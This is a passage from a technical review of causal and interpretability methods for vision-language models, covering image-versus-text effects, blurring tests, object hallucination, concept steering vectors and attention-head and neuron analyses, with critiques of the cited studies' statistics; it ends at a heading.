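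The three optimisation methods produced similar themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the VLMs have stable preferences. But the methods also shared an image editor and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, so the agreement may partly reflect the tendencies of those two models. The themes also describe what changed in the winning images, and some of those changes may have had no effect. For example, if the optimiser usually added plants and warm light together, both would become themes even if only the light influenced the VLMs.

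The researchers tested the themes by giving them to the image editor as instructions. For hotels and houses, the new edits shifted choices more than the simple edits did and came closer to the optimised versions. For job candidates, the new edits slightly outperformed the optimised versions, but for products they did worse than the simple edits. The first test reused the images the themes came from, but the results were similar on 20 new images per task.

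The researchers suspected that the product themes failed because what suits a backpack doesn't suit a bed, so they extracted separate themes for each category and tested them on new images. The themed edits won 59.2% of comparisons and the simple edits 55.9%. The researchers say this strongly supports their explanation, but with p ≈ 0.1, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

Each instruction listed all five or six themes for its task, so the results show at most that the themes together have an effect, not that any single theme does. The instructions also included a request for substantive rather than superficial changes, which the instruction for the simple edits lacked. Some of the gain may come from that request, and testing the same instruction without the themes would show how much.

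One could separate the themes' effects by adding each of the six to each hotel photograph with probability one half, then regressing the VLM's choices on the themes present. Every photograph would then help to estimate all six effects, and the regression could include combinations such as plants with warm light. With six themes, the Bonferroni threshold for each would be about 0.008. One would still need to check that an instruction to add warm light doesn't also add gold lamps.

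## Separating the effect of the image from the effect of the words

The concept "wine glass" can affect a VLM's answer to "Is this a restaurant?" even if the photograph shows no glass. The user may mention one in the question. A generative VLM that describes the scene before answering may write "a table with wine glasses", and every later word then depends on that phrase as well as on the picture. Training may also have linked glasses with restaurants, so "restaurant" becomes more likely whenever glasses are shown or mentioned. Researchers can edit the picture, reword the question and replace the words already generated (the prefix). They can't switch off the learned associations, but they can choose test cases in which those associations lead to the wrong answer.

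### A two-by-two design

To separate the picture from the words, one sets the concept independently in each. Every photograph gets a version with a glass and a version without, and the model receives each version with two texts. The first text is "There is a wine glass on the table. Is this a restaurant?" The second mentions a chair instead, so that the two texts have the same form. In this invented example, the cells give the average P(yes):

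| | Text mentions a chair | Text mentions a glass |
|---|---|---|
| No glass in the photograph | Y₀₀ = 0.50 | Y₀₁ = 0.62 |
| Glass in the photograph | Y₁₀ = 0.60 | Y₁₁ = 0.64 |

Each main effect is the average of two differences, and the interaction is the amount by which the text changes the effect of the image:

Image effect = ½[(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)] = ½(0.10 + 0.02) = 0.06

Text effect = ½[(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)] = ½(0.12 + 0.04) = 0.08

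Interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08

The interaction is negative because the image and the text are partly redundant, so a glass in the photograph adds little once the text has mentioned one. Together they raise P(yes) by 0.14. Removing the glass from the photograph first lowers P(yes) by only 0.02, which seems to leave 0.12 for the text. Removing the mention first lowers it by 0.04, which leaves 0.10 for the image. The image's share is therefore 0.02 or 0.10, depending on the order of removal. The main effects add up to 0.14 only because they average the two orders, which is a convention for dividing the overlap.

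The opposite problem occurs when the model needs both sources. Suppose the question is "Is the object named in this note on the table?" and P(yes) is 0.95 when the note names a glass and the photograph shows one, but 0.05 otherwise. Removing the glass from either the note or the photograph lowers P(yes) by 0.90, so the two shares add up to twice the total effect.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. In the earlier restaurant figures, glass and setting interact in log-odds but not in probability. Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If the four cells have independent noise of equal size, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so the same precision requires four times as many photographs.

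The cells where text and picture disagree have attracted the most research. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka built five datasets of mismatched images and texts for *Mixed Signals*. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) reports that a model becomes less likely to follow one source as its uncertainty about that source grows relative to its uncertainty about the other. A sentence about a glass should therefore affect the output more when the photograph is dark or the table is far away.

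*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues) tests whether models rely on learned associations by pairing each question with three images. A model can answer correctly for one image from text associations alone, but has to use the picture for the other two. GPT-4o scored 66.17% on this benchmark, while people were almost always right. Because the question stays the same, its wording can't explain why a model succeeds on one image and fails on another.

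### Image, question and earlier words at each step

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, follow the channels through an answer token by token. They keep the model's original answer fixed and compute how probable its tokens would be with different inputs. Let v be the image, q the question, aₜ the token at step t, and sₜ the first t tokens of the answer. The symbol ∅ marks an empty input. All the scores use the same reference, the probability of the answer so far with no image and no question:

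P₀ = P(sₜ | ∅, ∅)

Visual causal drive: VCD = log₂ [P(sₜ | v, ∅) / P₀]

Question causal drive: QCD = log₂ [Σ P(v′) P(sₜ | v′, q) / P₀], summed over images v′

Prefix causal drive: PCD = log₂ [Σ P(v′) P(q′ | v′) P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, v′, q′) / P₀], summed over images v′ and questions q′

A score of 3 bits means that the probability in the numerator is eight times the reference probability. The formulas assume that the image influences the question, since people usually write questions about a particular picture. They also assume that the image, question and earlier tokens all influence the next token, and that no common cause has been left out. The sums usually run over 20 samples from the test data, so the scores describe the model on that benchmark.

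Xiao and colleagues applied the measures to Qwen3-VL-8B on one image dataset and two video datasets, and to InternVL2-8B on the image dataset. The question and the image generally had the most influence early in an answer, while PCD rose quickly and stayed high. They describe this as a shift towards relying on the generated prefix.

Part of this transition follows from the formula. The numerator of PCD is the probability of one token, but the denominator is the probability of the whole answer so far, which shrinks with every token. Suppose each token has probability 0.5 whatever the image, question or prefix. After ten tokens, VCD and QCD are both zero, but PCD is log₂(0.5 / 0.5¹⁰) = 9 bits. Xiao and colleagues justify the numerator by noting that the earlier tokens have probability one once an intervention has fixed them. However, the denominator still includes those tokens' original probabilities,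 so PCD can rise even if they have no influence.

A simpler and more direct test is to remove each input and measure the average probability of the tokens in the original answers. This probability was 0.72 with every input present, and it fell to 0.65 without the image, 0.44 without the question and 0.03 without the answer's earlier tokens. The last figure partly reflects grammar, because a word from the middle of a sentence is unlikely to start an answer, whatever the image shows.

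Xiao and colleagues also compared the scores for 50 answers with reference values based on 100 new contexts per answer. QCD was off by 5.4 bits on average and PCD by 2.0 bits, compared with 7.8 and 3.7 bits for measures without the causal adjustment. They report that the adjustment reduced the errors by 34.8% and 47.1%, but these averages imply reductions of 30.5% and 44.8%. An error of 5.4 bits is a factor of more than 40 in probability.

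VLMBias is a set of pictures in which something familiar has been altered. The researchers tried to use the average PCD minus the average VCD to separate 112 answers that followed prior knowledge from 58 that followed the picture. This difference ranked a random prior-driven answer above a random picture-driven one 76.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. VCD alone ranked such pairs correctly 74.7% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so PCD may have added nothing.

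The average VCD was negative for both groups, at −7.84 and −5.63 bits. Even answers that followed the picture were therefore less probable with the picture and no question than with neither. Presumably, a model that receives only a picture starts to describe it, which makes a short answer such as "4" unlikely. The picture helps once the model knows what to count. None of the three scores isolates this interaction, but the same kind of calculation could measure it with a two-by-two design:

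log₂ P(sₜ | v, q) − log₂ P(sₜ | v, ∅) − log₂ P(sₜ | ∅, q) + log₂ P(sₜ | ∅, ∅)

### How the picture reaches the answer through the prompt

In text-driven grounding, visual information reaches the answer through the words of the prompt. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this route in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The models chose between two Italian descriptions of a video. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The researchers used 4,800 pairs of descriptions for 100 videos, blocked attention from selected words to the video in every layer, and recorded how often the model's choice changed. The questions were spatial, causal or temporal.

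| Words that could not attend to the video | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| The instruction, "Choose the correct description" | 5–9% |
| First description | 15–25% |
| Second description | 11–18% |
| Instruction and both descriptions | 19–26% |
| The response | 3–8% |

Blocking the instruction and both descriptions removed roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy gain from the video on spatial and causal questions. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on spatial questions fell from 67% to 55%, and it scored 54% with no video. Most of the useful visual information therefore passed through the prompt, mainly through the two descriptions. The instruction's small effect is unsurprising because its wording is the same for every video and names nothing in the video.

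This result concerns the route that information takes and doesn't mean that the words outweigh the video. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) analyzes ten VLMs, including cases such as a model calling a blue banana yellow, and reports that image tokens carry almost all of the causal effect and text tokens carry none. The two findings are compatible if visual information moves from the image tokens into the text tokens, as the earlier activation swaps suggested.

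The temporal questions show the influence of learned associations more clearly. When Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL assigned the higher probability to the correct one in only 43% of temporal pairs. When it answered "A" or "B" instead, it was right 77% of the time. When the correct description contained "while", its accuracy was 12% without the video and 13% with it. The model apparently assigned some wordings so much more probability than others that the video hardly affected the result.

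Partial information decomposition divides the information about a model's decision into four parts: what only the image provides, what only the text provides, what either one provides by itself (redundancy), and what only the two together provide (synergy). *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses it to distinguish models that combine image and text from those that rely on one of them.

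The results differ widely. In two LLaVA 7B models, *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) attributes about 82% of the information at the decision layer to language alone, about 6% to vision alone and less than 2% to synergy. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* finds high synergy on tasks that require reasoning or locating things in a picture, and more reliance on language alone for knowledge questions. The choice of models and tasks may explain part of the difference. The layer measured also matters, because if visual information has moved into the text tokens by the last layer, an analysis of that layer may count it as language.

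### Hiding the region that the question asks about

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across six VLMs and three benchmarks, blurring the relevant part of an image left the output nearly unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Software picked out the main noun in each question, then located and blurred the corresponding region of the image. Zhang counted the output as nearly unchanged if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur was below 0.05.

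This threshold allows fairly large changes. If blurring a wine glass lowers P(yes) from 0.60 to 0.50, the divergence is only 0.02, using natural logarithms. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 also stays below 0.05, even though the more likely answer changes from yes to no. In a sample of 200 cases with Qwen3-VL-8B, the divergence was below 0.05 in 41.5% of cases, but below 0.01 in only 24.5%.

The models did make some use of the pictures. When Zhang blurred the whole image in the same sample, only 6% of outputs stayed below the threshold. The blurred region may have been unnecessary because the rest of the picture supported the same answer. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the image tokens with large causal effects often lie outside the region that shows the target.

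Blurring part of an image should sometimes leave the output unchanged. The POPE benchmark asks whether a picture contains a particular object, and the correct answer is often no. The software failed to find a region in fewer than 3% of cases on POPE and MMVP, so it must often have selected something else when the object was absent. Blurring that region should not change the model's answer. In the fifth of POPE cases where blurring changed Qwen3-VL's output least, the model was wrong only 10.5% of the time.

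Zhang argues that visual information is lost between the vision encoder and the language model. On 83 insensitive cases, probes on the six models' encoders distinguished blurred from original images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. But a probe can detect softened edges even if the object is still recognisable. Showing that the language model missed relevant information would require a probe for the answer itself.

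Whether the models or the test sets are at fault depends on the question. Different models tended to be insensitive to the same cases (average rank correlation 0.40), which Zhang attributes to the cases themselves and to similar pretraining. Zhou and colleagues, who tested models on the three-legged ostrich, also gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of answers stayed the same at every level of blur and still earned credit, so those benchmarks don't always require fine visual detail. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether benchmark scores reflect the use of visual evidence, and the survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which VLMs relied heavily on text.

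If a model says that a pictured three-legged ostrich has two legs, the model is at fault, not the benchmark, because only the picture provides the right answer. Zhang's figures combine such failures with cases in which the model had enough evidence without the image, so they don't show how often models wrongly ignore an image.

### Objects mentioned because of their usual companions

Associations can also make a model mention something that isn't in the image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Who Brings the Frisbee* that InstructBLIP described a boy running across a grassy field as holding a frisbee. They suspected that objects present in a picture cause the model to add objects that usually appear with them. To find which objects might have this effect, they counted how often each correctly named object appeared in descriptions that also contained invented ones. For InstructBLIP,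 the most frequent were "tree" and "water". These counts don't establish a cause, because trees and water may simply be common in the photographs.

Huang and colleagues therefore changed the pictures and the prompts. The table shows the results on AMBER, a benchmark for objects that models invent. The first number in each pair is for InstructBLIP and the second is for mPLUG-Owl2.

| Change | Rate of invented objects (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
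|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 / 9.0 | 52.4 / 53.0 |
| Small rabbit pasted into a corner | 5.5 / 6.4 | 47.8 / 44.7 |
| Suspected inducing object removed | 11.7 / 12.9 | 56.8 / 54.0 |
| Foreground and background described separately | 5.6 / 5.6 | 53.2 / 54.3 |

Removing the suspected cause is the most direct test, and on this benchmark it increased invention. Huang and colleagues suggest that removing large objects left traces in the background that led to new errors. On COCO, another set of photographs, the same edit reduced invention for InstructBLIP but had mixed results for mPLUG-Owl2. The experiments therefore don't confirm that the removed objects caused the invention.

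Pasting in a rabbit made the models invent fewer objects, but it left the grass in place and also made them mention fewer real objects. On COCO, mPLUG-Owl2 invented fewer objects after the researchers blended in something unrelated to the scene, but slightly more after they blended in something related. This gives some support to the idea that associations cause the inventions.

The field may also affect the output through the description. Once InstructBLIP has written "a lush green field", those words could make "frisbee" more likely without further influence from the picture. A two-by-two test would keep the boy in every image, replace the grass with pavement in half of them, and independently change "field" to "street" in the prefix, then measure the probability of "frisbee" as the next noun.

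### Subtracting the effect of spurious cues

Wu and colleagues use direct and indirect effects to correct a model's answers. In a dataset for detecting sarcasm, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often with the label "sarcastic", and a model can learn these associations. The researchers want to keep the direct effect of the relevant content and remove what the spurious context contributes. They run the model three times: on the full post, on only the spurious parts of the text, and on only the spurious parts of the image. The corrected scores are

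p̃ = p₀ − αpᵢ − βpₜ

where p₀, pᵢ and pₜ are the probabilities from the full, image-only and text-only runs. They choose the weights α and β, between 0 and 1, to give the best classification on a validation set. In other versions, they train the model to give the wrong label when it receives only the spurious parts. They report improvements on sarcasm detection and sentiment analysis.

Better classification doesn't show that the subtraction isolates a direct effect. To measure that effect, one would remove the mug and keep the relevant content, but Wu and colleagues do the reverse. The two approaches agree only if the effects of the mug and the relevant content are additive. Suppose a post is sarcastic because of its wording, and the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.60 with or without the mug. If the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.80 for the mug alone, then with α =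 0.5 and β = 0 the corrected scores are 0.20 for "sarcastic" and 0.30 for "not sarcastic", so the correction changes a right answer to a wrong one even though the mug had no effect on the original answer.

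## Adding and subtracting concept vectors inside the model

Researchers can also change a concept in the model's activations and leave the photograph alone. They usually do this with a concept vector, a direction in the activations that they take to represent the concept. To make one for "wine glass", a researcher runs N counterfactual pairs through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt. If h⁺ᵢ is the activation for photograph i with the glass and h⁻ᵢ the activation without it, the vector is

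v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Steering adds a multiple of v while the model processes another photograph:

h ← h + αv

At α = 1, the change is as large as the average shift between the two versions at that layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same method for language models, using pairs of prompts instead of pairs of images.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so v does not depend on how the photographs are paired. Counterfactual pairs still help because they make the two groups alike in everything except the concept. If the editing software also removed a fork from 30 of 100 photographs, v would contain roughly 0.3 of a "fork" vector. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reduces such errors by generating a baseline image and editing it towards both poles of a concept,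 such as happy and sad, so that both images in a pair have been edited. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a driving simulator to produce traffic scenes that differ only in the concept.

Deng and colleagues include a proof that this difference, v, is the safest direction to add. Adding v raises the output of every linear predictor of the concept that does better than a constant guess, whereas any other direction could lower the output of some such predictor. Like TCAV's vectors, however, v also represents whatever else distinguishes the photographs with glasses, such as tablecloths.

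### What steering can show

Experiments with a concept vector v can support three different claims. The first is that adding v makes the model mention a glass that isn't there. The second is that subtracting v stops it from mentioning a glass that is there. The third is that v carries the effect of a real glass from the photograph to the answer. Only the third is directly about what the model normally uses, and the first two can be true without it.

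To test whether v carries the effect, one can keep the glass in the photograph but give the activation its "no glass" value along v. With r as v scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h⁺ − [(h⁺ − h⁻) · r] r

Suppose again that P(yes) is 0.60 with the glass and 0.50 without it. If P(yes) falls to 0.51 with h′, almost all of the effect depends on v. If it stays at 0.59, almost none does, even if adding v to the photograph without the glass raises P(yes) to 0.60. The model might, for example, normally carry the information along another direction, or read it again from the image tokens in a later layer. The test should use photographs that were not used to compute v.

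### Steering six models

Deng and colleagues computed vectors from 100 image pairs per concept and added them with α = 1, one layer at a time. They used GPT-4o to compare the descriptions before and after steering and judge whether the concept was present. Each cell gives the success rate at the best layer, then a ratio ρ, explained below.

| Model | Entities | Styles | Emotions | Abstract concepts |
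|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.637 / 0.88 | 0.215 / 0.92 | 0.790 / 0.85 | 0.244 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.610 / 0.92 | 0.291 / 0.94 | 0.556 / 0.89 | 0.174 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.647 / 0.95 | 0.562 / 0.97 | 0.673 / 0.93 | 0.160 / 0.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.395 / 0.93 | 0.118 / 0.90 | 0.730 / 0.86 | 0.276 / 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.596 / 0.92 | 0.154 / 0.85 | 0.900 / 0.93 | 0.304 / 0.84 |
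| Gemma3-27B | 0.639 / 0.98 | 0.200 / 0.93 | 0.873 / 0.94 | 0.360 / 0.84 |
| Average | 0.587 / 0.93 | 0.257 / 0.92 | 0.754 / 0.90 | 0.253 / 0.83 |

Adding a vector can put a concept into the output. With a "fish" vector added, one model described a glass on a table of fruit as containing what appeared to be a fish. No baseline is subtracted from the success rates, though. Under its instructions, GPT-4o also counts a steered description as a success if it keeps a concept that was already in the original description, so the rate could be above zero without any steering.

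The four categories also differ in how the researchers made the vectors. For entities, they paired photographs with copies from which an editor had removed an object, and for styles, they paired photographs with stylised versions. The emotion and abstract sets contain no such counterfactual pairs. For "sadness", the researchers compared sad pictures with different pictures that show contentment, and for "peace", they compared doves and quiet landscapes with battlefields. The "peace" vector may therefore represent smoke, soldiers or the colour of the sky. The gap between emotions and entities could come from the image sets as well as from the models.

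The prompts may also help explain why emotions are easier to steer than entities. The researchers asked for a concise description when extracting entity vectors, but for "the emotional atmosphere" when extracting emotion vectors. They recorded the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, so an emotion vector may partly represent the first word of the answer. One unsteered answer about emotion begins "Peaceful and vibrant", while descriptions of objects tend to begin "The image shows". The prompt itself can't put the word "sad" into the vector, because it names the category and never the concept, and both images receive the same prompt. Extracting the emotion vectors with a neutral prompt would show how much the prompt matters.

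Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many. Their index of spread is near 0 if one layer has all the effect and 1 if every layer has the same effect. When calculated from success rates, the index averages 0.071 for entities and 0.429 for abstract concepts. But it is almost the same for both when calculated from the change in the concept's internal score (0.932 and 0.942), and low for both when calculated from the similarity between the text and the concept (0.024 and 0.038).

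The index is also very sensitive to small errors by the judge. In a model with 30 layers, a success rate of 0.60 at one layer and zero elsewhere gives an index of 0.03. If the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly reports a success 1% of the time at the other layers, the index rises to 0.36. The results are therefore weak evidence about where models store concepts.

Another experiment used a vector for the auxiliary lines that people draw to solve geometry problems. Adding it made words such as "parallel" more likely but not words such as "connect", and it hardly improved the answers. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a gap between perception and reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the vector is an average over many problems, so it can't indicate which line a particular problem needs.

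### The ratio of indirect to total effect

The ratio ρ is the part of the study that comes closest to testing whether v carries the effect of a real image change. Let z be the logit of the concept's word, x⁺ an image with the concept and x⁻ one without it:

TE = Σᵢ [z(x⁺ᵢ) − z(x⁻ᵢ)]

NIE = Σᵢ [z(x⁻ᵢ, with αv added) − z(x⁻ᵢ)]

ρ = NIE / TE

The total effect (TE) comes from changing the image, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) comes from adding v while the image still lacks the concept. If changing the image raises the logit by 5 on average and adding v raises it by 4.5, ρ is 4.5/5 = 0.9. Deng and colleagues interpret their high values of ρ as strong evidence that the vectors genuinely represent the concepts.

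At the last layer, however, ρ will be close to 1 almost regardless of what v represents. Only a normalisation step and a linear map separate that layer from the logits, and the formulas use the same pairs that produced v, so adding the average difference in activations changes the average logit by about as much as changing the images did. Even a vector that mixed glasses with forks would have a ρ close to 1. A high ρ is better evidence at earlier layers, because the later layers could respond differently to v than to a real image. The paper doesn't report which layer its ρ values come from.

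Errors on individual images can also cancel. If two edits raise the logit by 4 and 0, and adding v raises it by 2 both times, ρ is 1 even though adding v misses the edit's effect by 2 on each image. For emotions and abstract concepts, the "total effect" is a difference between unrelated photographs, so other differences between the photographs can confound it.

The abstract concepts have a fairly high ρ (0.83) but a low success rate (0.253). Perhaps models rarely write "justice" even when shown real photographs of it. If so, the low success rate reflects how models describe such pictures and doesn't mean that the vectors are poor.

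### Why the internal score rose when mentions fell

Deng and colleagues measure the internal score with what they call Logit Boost:

Logit Boost = exp(z after steering) / exp(z before steering)

The highest value in the study, 5.2 × 10²¹, corresponds to a logit increase of about 50. The word didn't necessarily become that much more likely, because probabilities depend on differences between logits. If every word's logit rises by 50, no probability changes. A single sample can also account for almost all of an average of such ratios. If one of 5,000 samples has a logit increase of 50 and the others have none, the average is still about 10¹⁸.

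Logit Boost predicted the output poorly in the study's own results. For abstract concepts in Gemma3-4B, even the best layer had a Logit Boost of 0.000092, a logit decrease of about 9, but the success rate was 0.304. Adding entity vectors produced a higher Logit Boost with blank white images than with photographs or random noise, but the model mentioned the entity least often with the blank images.

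In reverse steering, Deng and colleagues subtracted the vector while the models processed photographs that did show the object. The models mentioned the object much less often, especially with subtraction in deeper layers, but Logit Boost for its name rose to between 10⁶ and 10⁸. They suggest that the image encoder keeps supplying evidence of the object through cross-attention layers, and that the model overcompensates for the missing vector.

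The models in the study don't have cross-attention layers, which are separate layers where text tokens look up information from an image encoder. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen-VL and Gemma as projecting visual features into the language model's token space, and Wang and colleagues place the LLaVA models in the same group. Qwen3-VL does receive extra visual features, but only in its first three layers. Text tokens in all these models can still attend to image tokens through ordinary self-attention, so a later layer could recover evidence of the object. Blocking this attention after the subtraction would test whether this happens.

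The rise may also occur without compensation. Suppose the logit of "glass" rises from 10 to 25 and the logit of "cup" rises from 9 to 40. Logit Boost for "glass" is about 3 million, but its odds against "cup" fall from 2.7 to about 0.0000003. The model would stop mentioning a glass even though the word's logit had risen. Reporting the log-probability of "glass" would distinguish this case from real compensation.

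In any experiment that removes part of a model, other components may compensate for the loss. If one attention head normally adds 0.10 to P(yes), and a second head adds 0.07 more than usual when the first is removed, then removing the first lowers P(yes) by only 0.03. If a researcher repeated the removal with the second head fixed at its original output, P(yes) would fall by 0.10. The difference of 0.07 between the two results would measure the compensation.

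### Steering strength and control vectors

Steering can also move activations to values that no real input produces. Suppose activations for photographs without a glass average 0 along v, those for photographs with a glass average 4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Adding v with α = 1 moves the activation for a typical photograph without a glass to 4. Using α = 5 moves it to 20, 16 standard deviations above the average for photographs with a glass. Even α = 1 gives 8 if the photograph already shows a glass, and subtracting v from a photograph without one gives −4. The model's behavior at such values may have little to do with how it treats ordinary photographs.

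In Deng and colleagues' experiments, success improved as α rose from 0.1 to 1. At α = 5, it remained high in the middle layers but fell sharply near the end of the network. The text's similarity to the concept still increased, perhaps because the model repeated related words without forming a coherent description. A measure based only on the concept's presence can therefore give incoherent text a high score.

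Savietto and colleagues avoid choosing α. To turn red into blue, they remove each image token's component along the "red" vector and add a component of the same size along the "blue" vector:

h′ = h − (h · r_red) r_red + (h · r_red) r_blue

Tokens with little "red" in them hardly change. The vectors for six colours came from drawings of coloured shapes and were tested on 60 real photographs with Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. In one example, Qwen fluently described a red rose as blue. Vectors from averages consistently worked better than those from trained probes, so the direction that best detects a colour is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

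A control vector shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept itself. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as v. Qwen2.5-VL's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. A random vector is therefore nearly unrelated to anything the model represents, so it is an easy control to beat. The vector of another concept, such as "pepper mill", is harder to beat. A third control is made by swapping the two images in a random half of the pairs before averaging, then scaling the result to the length of v.

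Deng and colleagues compared emotions in this way. Each emotion's vector raised the score of its own words most, and "anger", "disgust" and "fear" had little effect on each other's words, which supports the claim that the vectors are specific. The reverse-steering experiment lacks this control, so some of the fall in mentions could come from general damage to the description.

### Attention heads and neurons

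Wang and colleagues' *V-SEAM* looks for the parts of a model that carry the effect of an image edit. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, and edited the relevant part of each picture. They then ran the model on the edited picture, replaced activations at one layer with those from the original, and measured how far the logit of the original answer recovered. This method, activation patching, tests whether activations carry a real change in the image, but it swaps whole activations rather than a single direction. The researchers kept only cases where the edit had changed a correct answer, so the effect sizes don't apply to pictures in general.

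Restoring image tokens mattered most in the early layers, and restoring question tokens mattered more in later ones. The models combined image and question earlier for objects than for attributes and relations.

Each layer also has attention heads, which collect information from other tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero. They called a head positive if replacing its output lowered the probability of answers the model had got right, and negative if doing so raised the probability of the correct answer where the model had been wrong. The table shows average accuracy after changing the selected heads.

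| Change | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Ten positive heads removed | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Positive heads strengthened, negative heads weakened | 89.5% | 91.7% |

The random heads made almost no difference, so the selected heads matter for these questions. Choosing and testing heads on the same questions can inflate the gains, but heads chosen using only 10% of the questions still raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.3%. On the POPE benchmark, the original heads produced gains of only 0.8 to 1.8 points, so part of the improvement is specific to the first set of questions.

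Positive heads differed between objects, attributes and relations, but several negative heads were the same for all three. One LLaVA head was positive for objects and negative for relations. The researchers chose these heads using unedited pictures. The "attribute" heads therefore help answer questions about attributes, but may not carry the effect of changing an attribute. Copying their outputs between the original and edited pictures would test whether they do.

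Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, extend this work to individual neurons with a method called HONES. A neuron here is one number inside a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. If neuron i has activation zᵢ and writes in direction wᵢ, and u is the direction that raises the correct answer's score, its contribution is

cᵢ = zᵢ (wᵢ · u)

HONES switches off the most important attention heads one at a time and ranks neurons by how much their contributions fall. Neurons that help with the answer but don't depend on those heads therefore rank low. The researchers used 7,000 images to choose neurons, then suppressed the top 1% on 3,000 other images. The figures are the average relative drop in performance on answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching captions to images.

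| Suppressed neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Ranked without using attention heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Ranked using random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Ranked by HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Highly active neurons are a stricter comparison than random neurons, because many random neurons may contribute almost nothing. HONES still had about twice the effect in that comparison. Learning a scaling factor for each neuron in the most influential groups also raised the average score from 0.572 to 0.595 for LLaVA and from 0.626 to 0.640 for Qwen. Doing the same with random neurons had almost no effect. Because these results concern whole tasks, they identify neurons the model depends on to answer questions rather than neurons that represent a particular concept, such as "wine glass".

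### Editing visual information at different layers

An edit can fail because it is made at too late a layer. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou and colleagues deleted part of the visual contribution at one layer at a time, scaled every edit to the same strength, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The effect peaked, then fell and stayed low. They call the start of this low region the Evidence Anchoring Boundary and define it as the first layer after the peak where both the average over three layers and the 75th percentile of the remaining layers are below 10% of the peak. They set the boundary with 48 questions and measured the effects on 72 others.

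| Model | Layers | Boundary | Average effect before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 60 | 33 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 40 | 18.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 18 | 25.0 |

The rule itself produces some contrast between the early and late regions, but the large ratios on new questions show that the regions do differ. Zhou and colleagues note that a smooth decline could also satisfy the rule, so the boundary need not be a sudden change. The boundary also applies only to this kind of edit. After it, the answer readable from the intermediate activations was often still developing. Judging by the earlier activation swaps, the visual information had probably moved to the text tokens by then. If so, adding a "wine glass" vector to the image tokens at a late layer could have no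 effect even if the glass matters to the answer, while adding it to the last token at that layer could have one.

An edit can change an answer without improving it. Zhou and colleagues also subtracted the preference that remains without the visual information, as in the earlier yellow-bus example, and measured how often models then chose the right claim.

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
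|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes where the remaining preference is wrong | +13.4 | +7.7 | +17.8 |
| All attributes | −0.4 | −4.9 | −0.3 |
| Objects in direct contact | −5.3 | −16.0 | not tested |
| All attributes, selective subtraction | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 |

The gains in the first row could not have been negative, because the researchers used the correct answers to pick cases where the subtracted preference was for the wrong claim. Subtracting such a preference always favours the right claim. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 13.4 points are about 70 corrected pairs out of 521. Over all 2,378 pairs there was a net loss of about 10, so subtraction must have turned about 80 of the others from right to wrong. The selective version subtracts only where separate calibration images suggest it will help. Its gains are small, but all three confidence intervals exclude zero.

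### Shift vectors after fine-tuning

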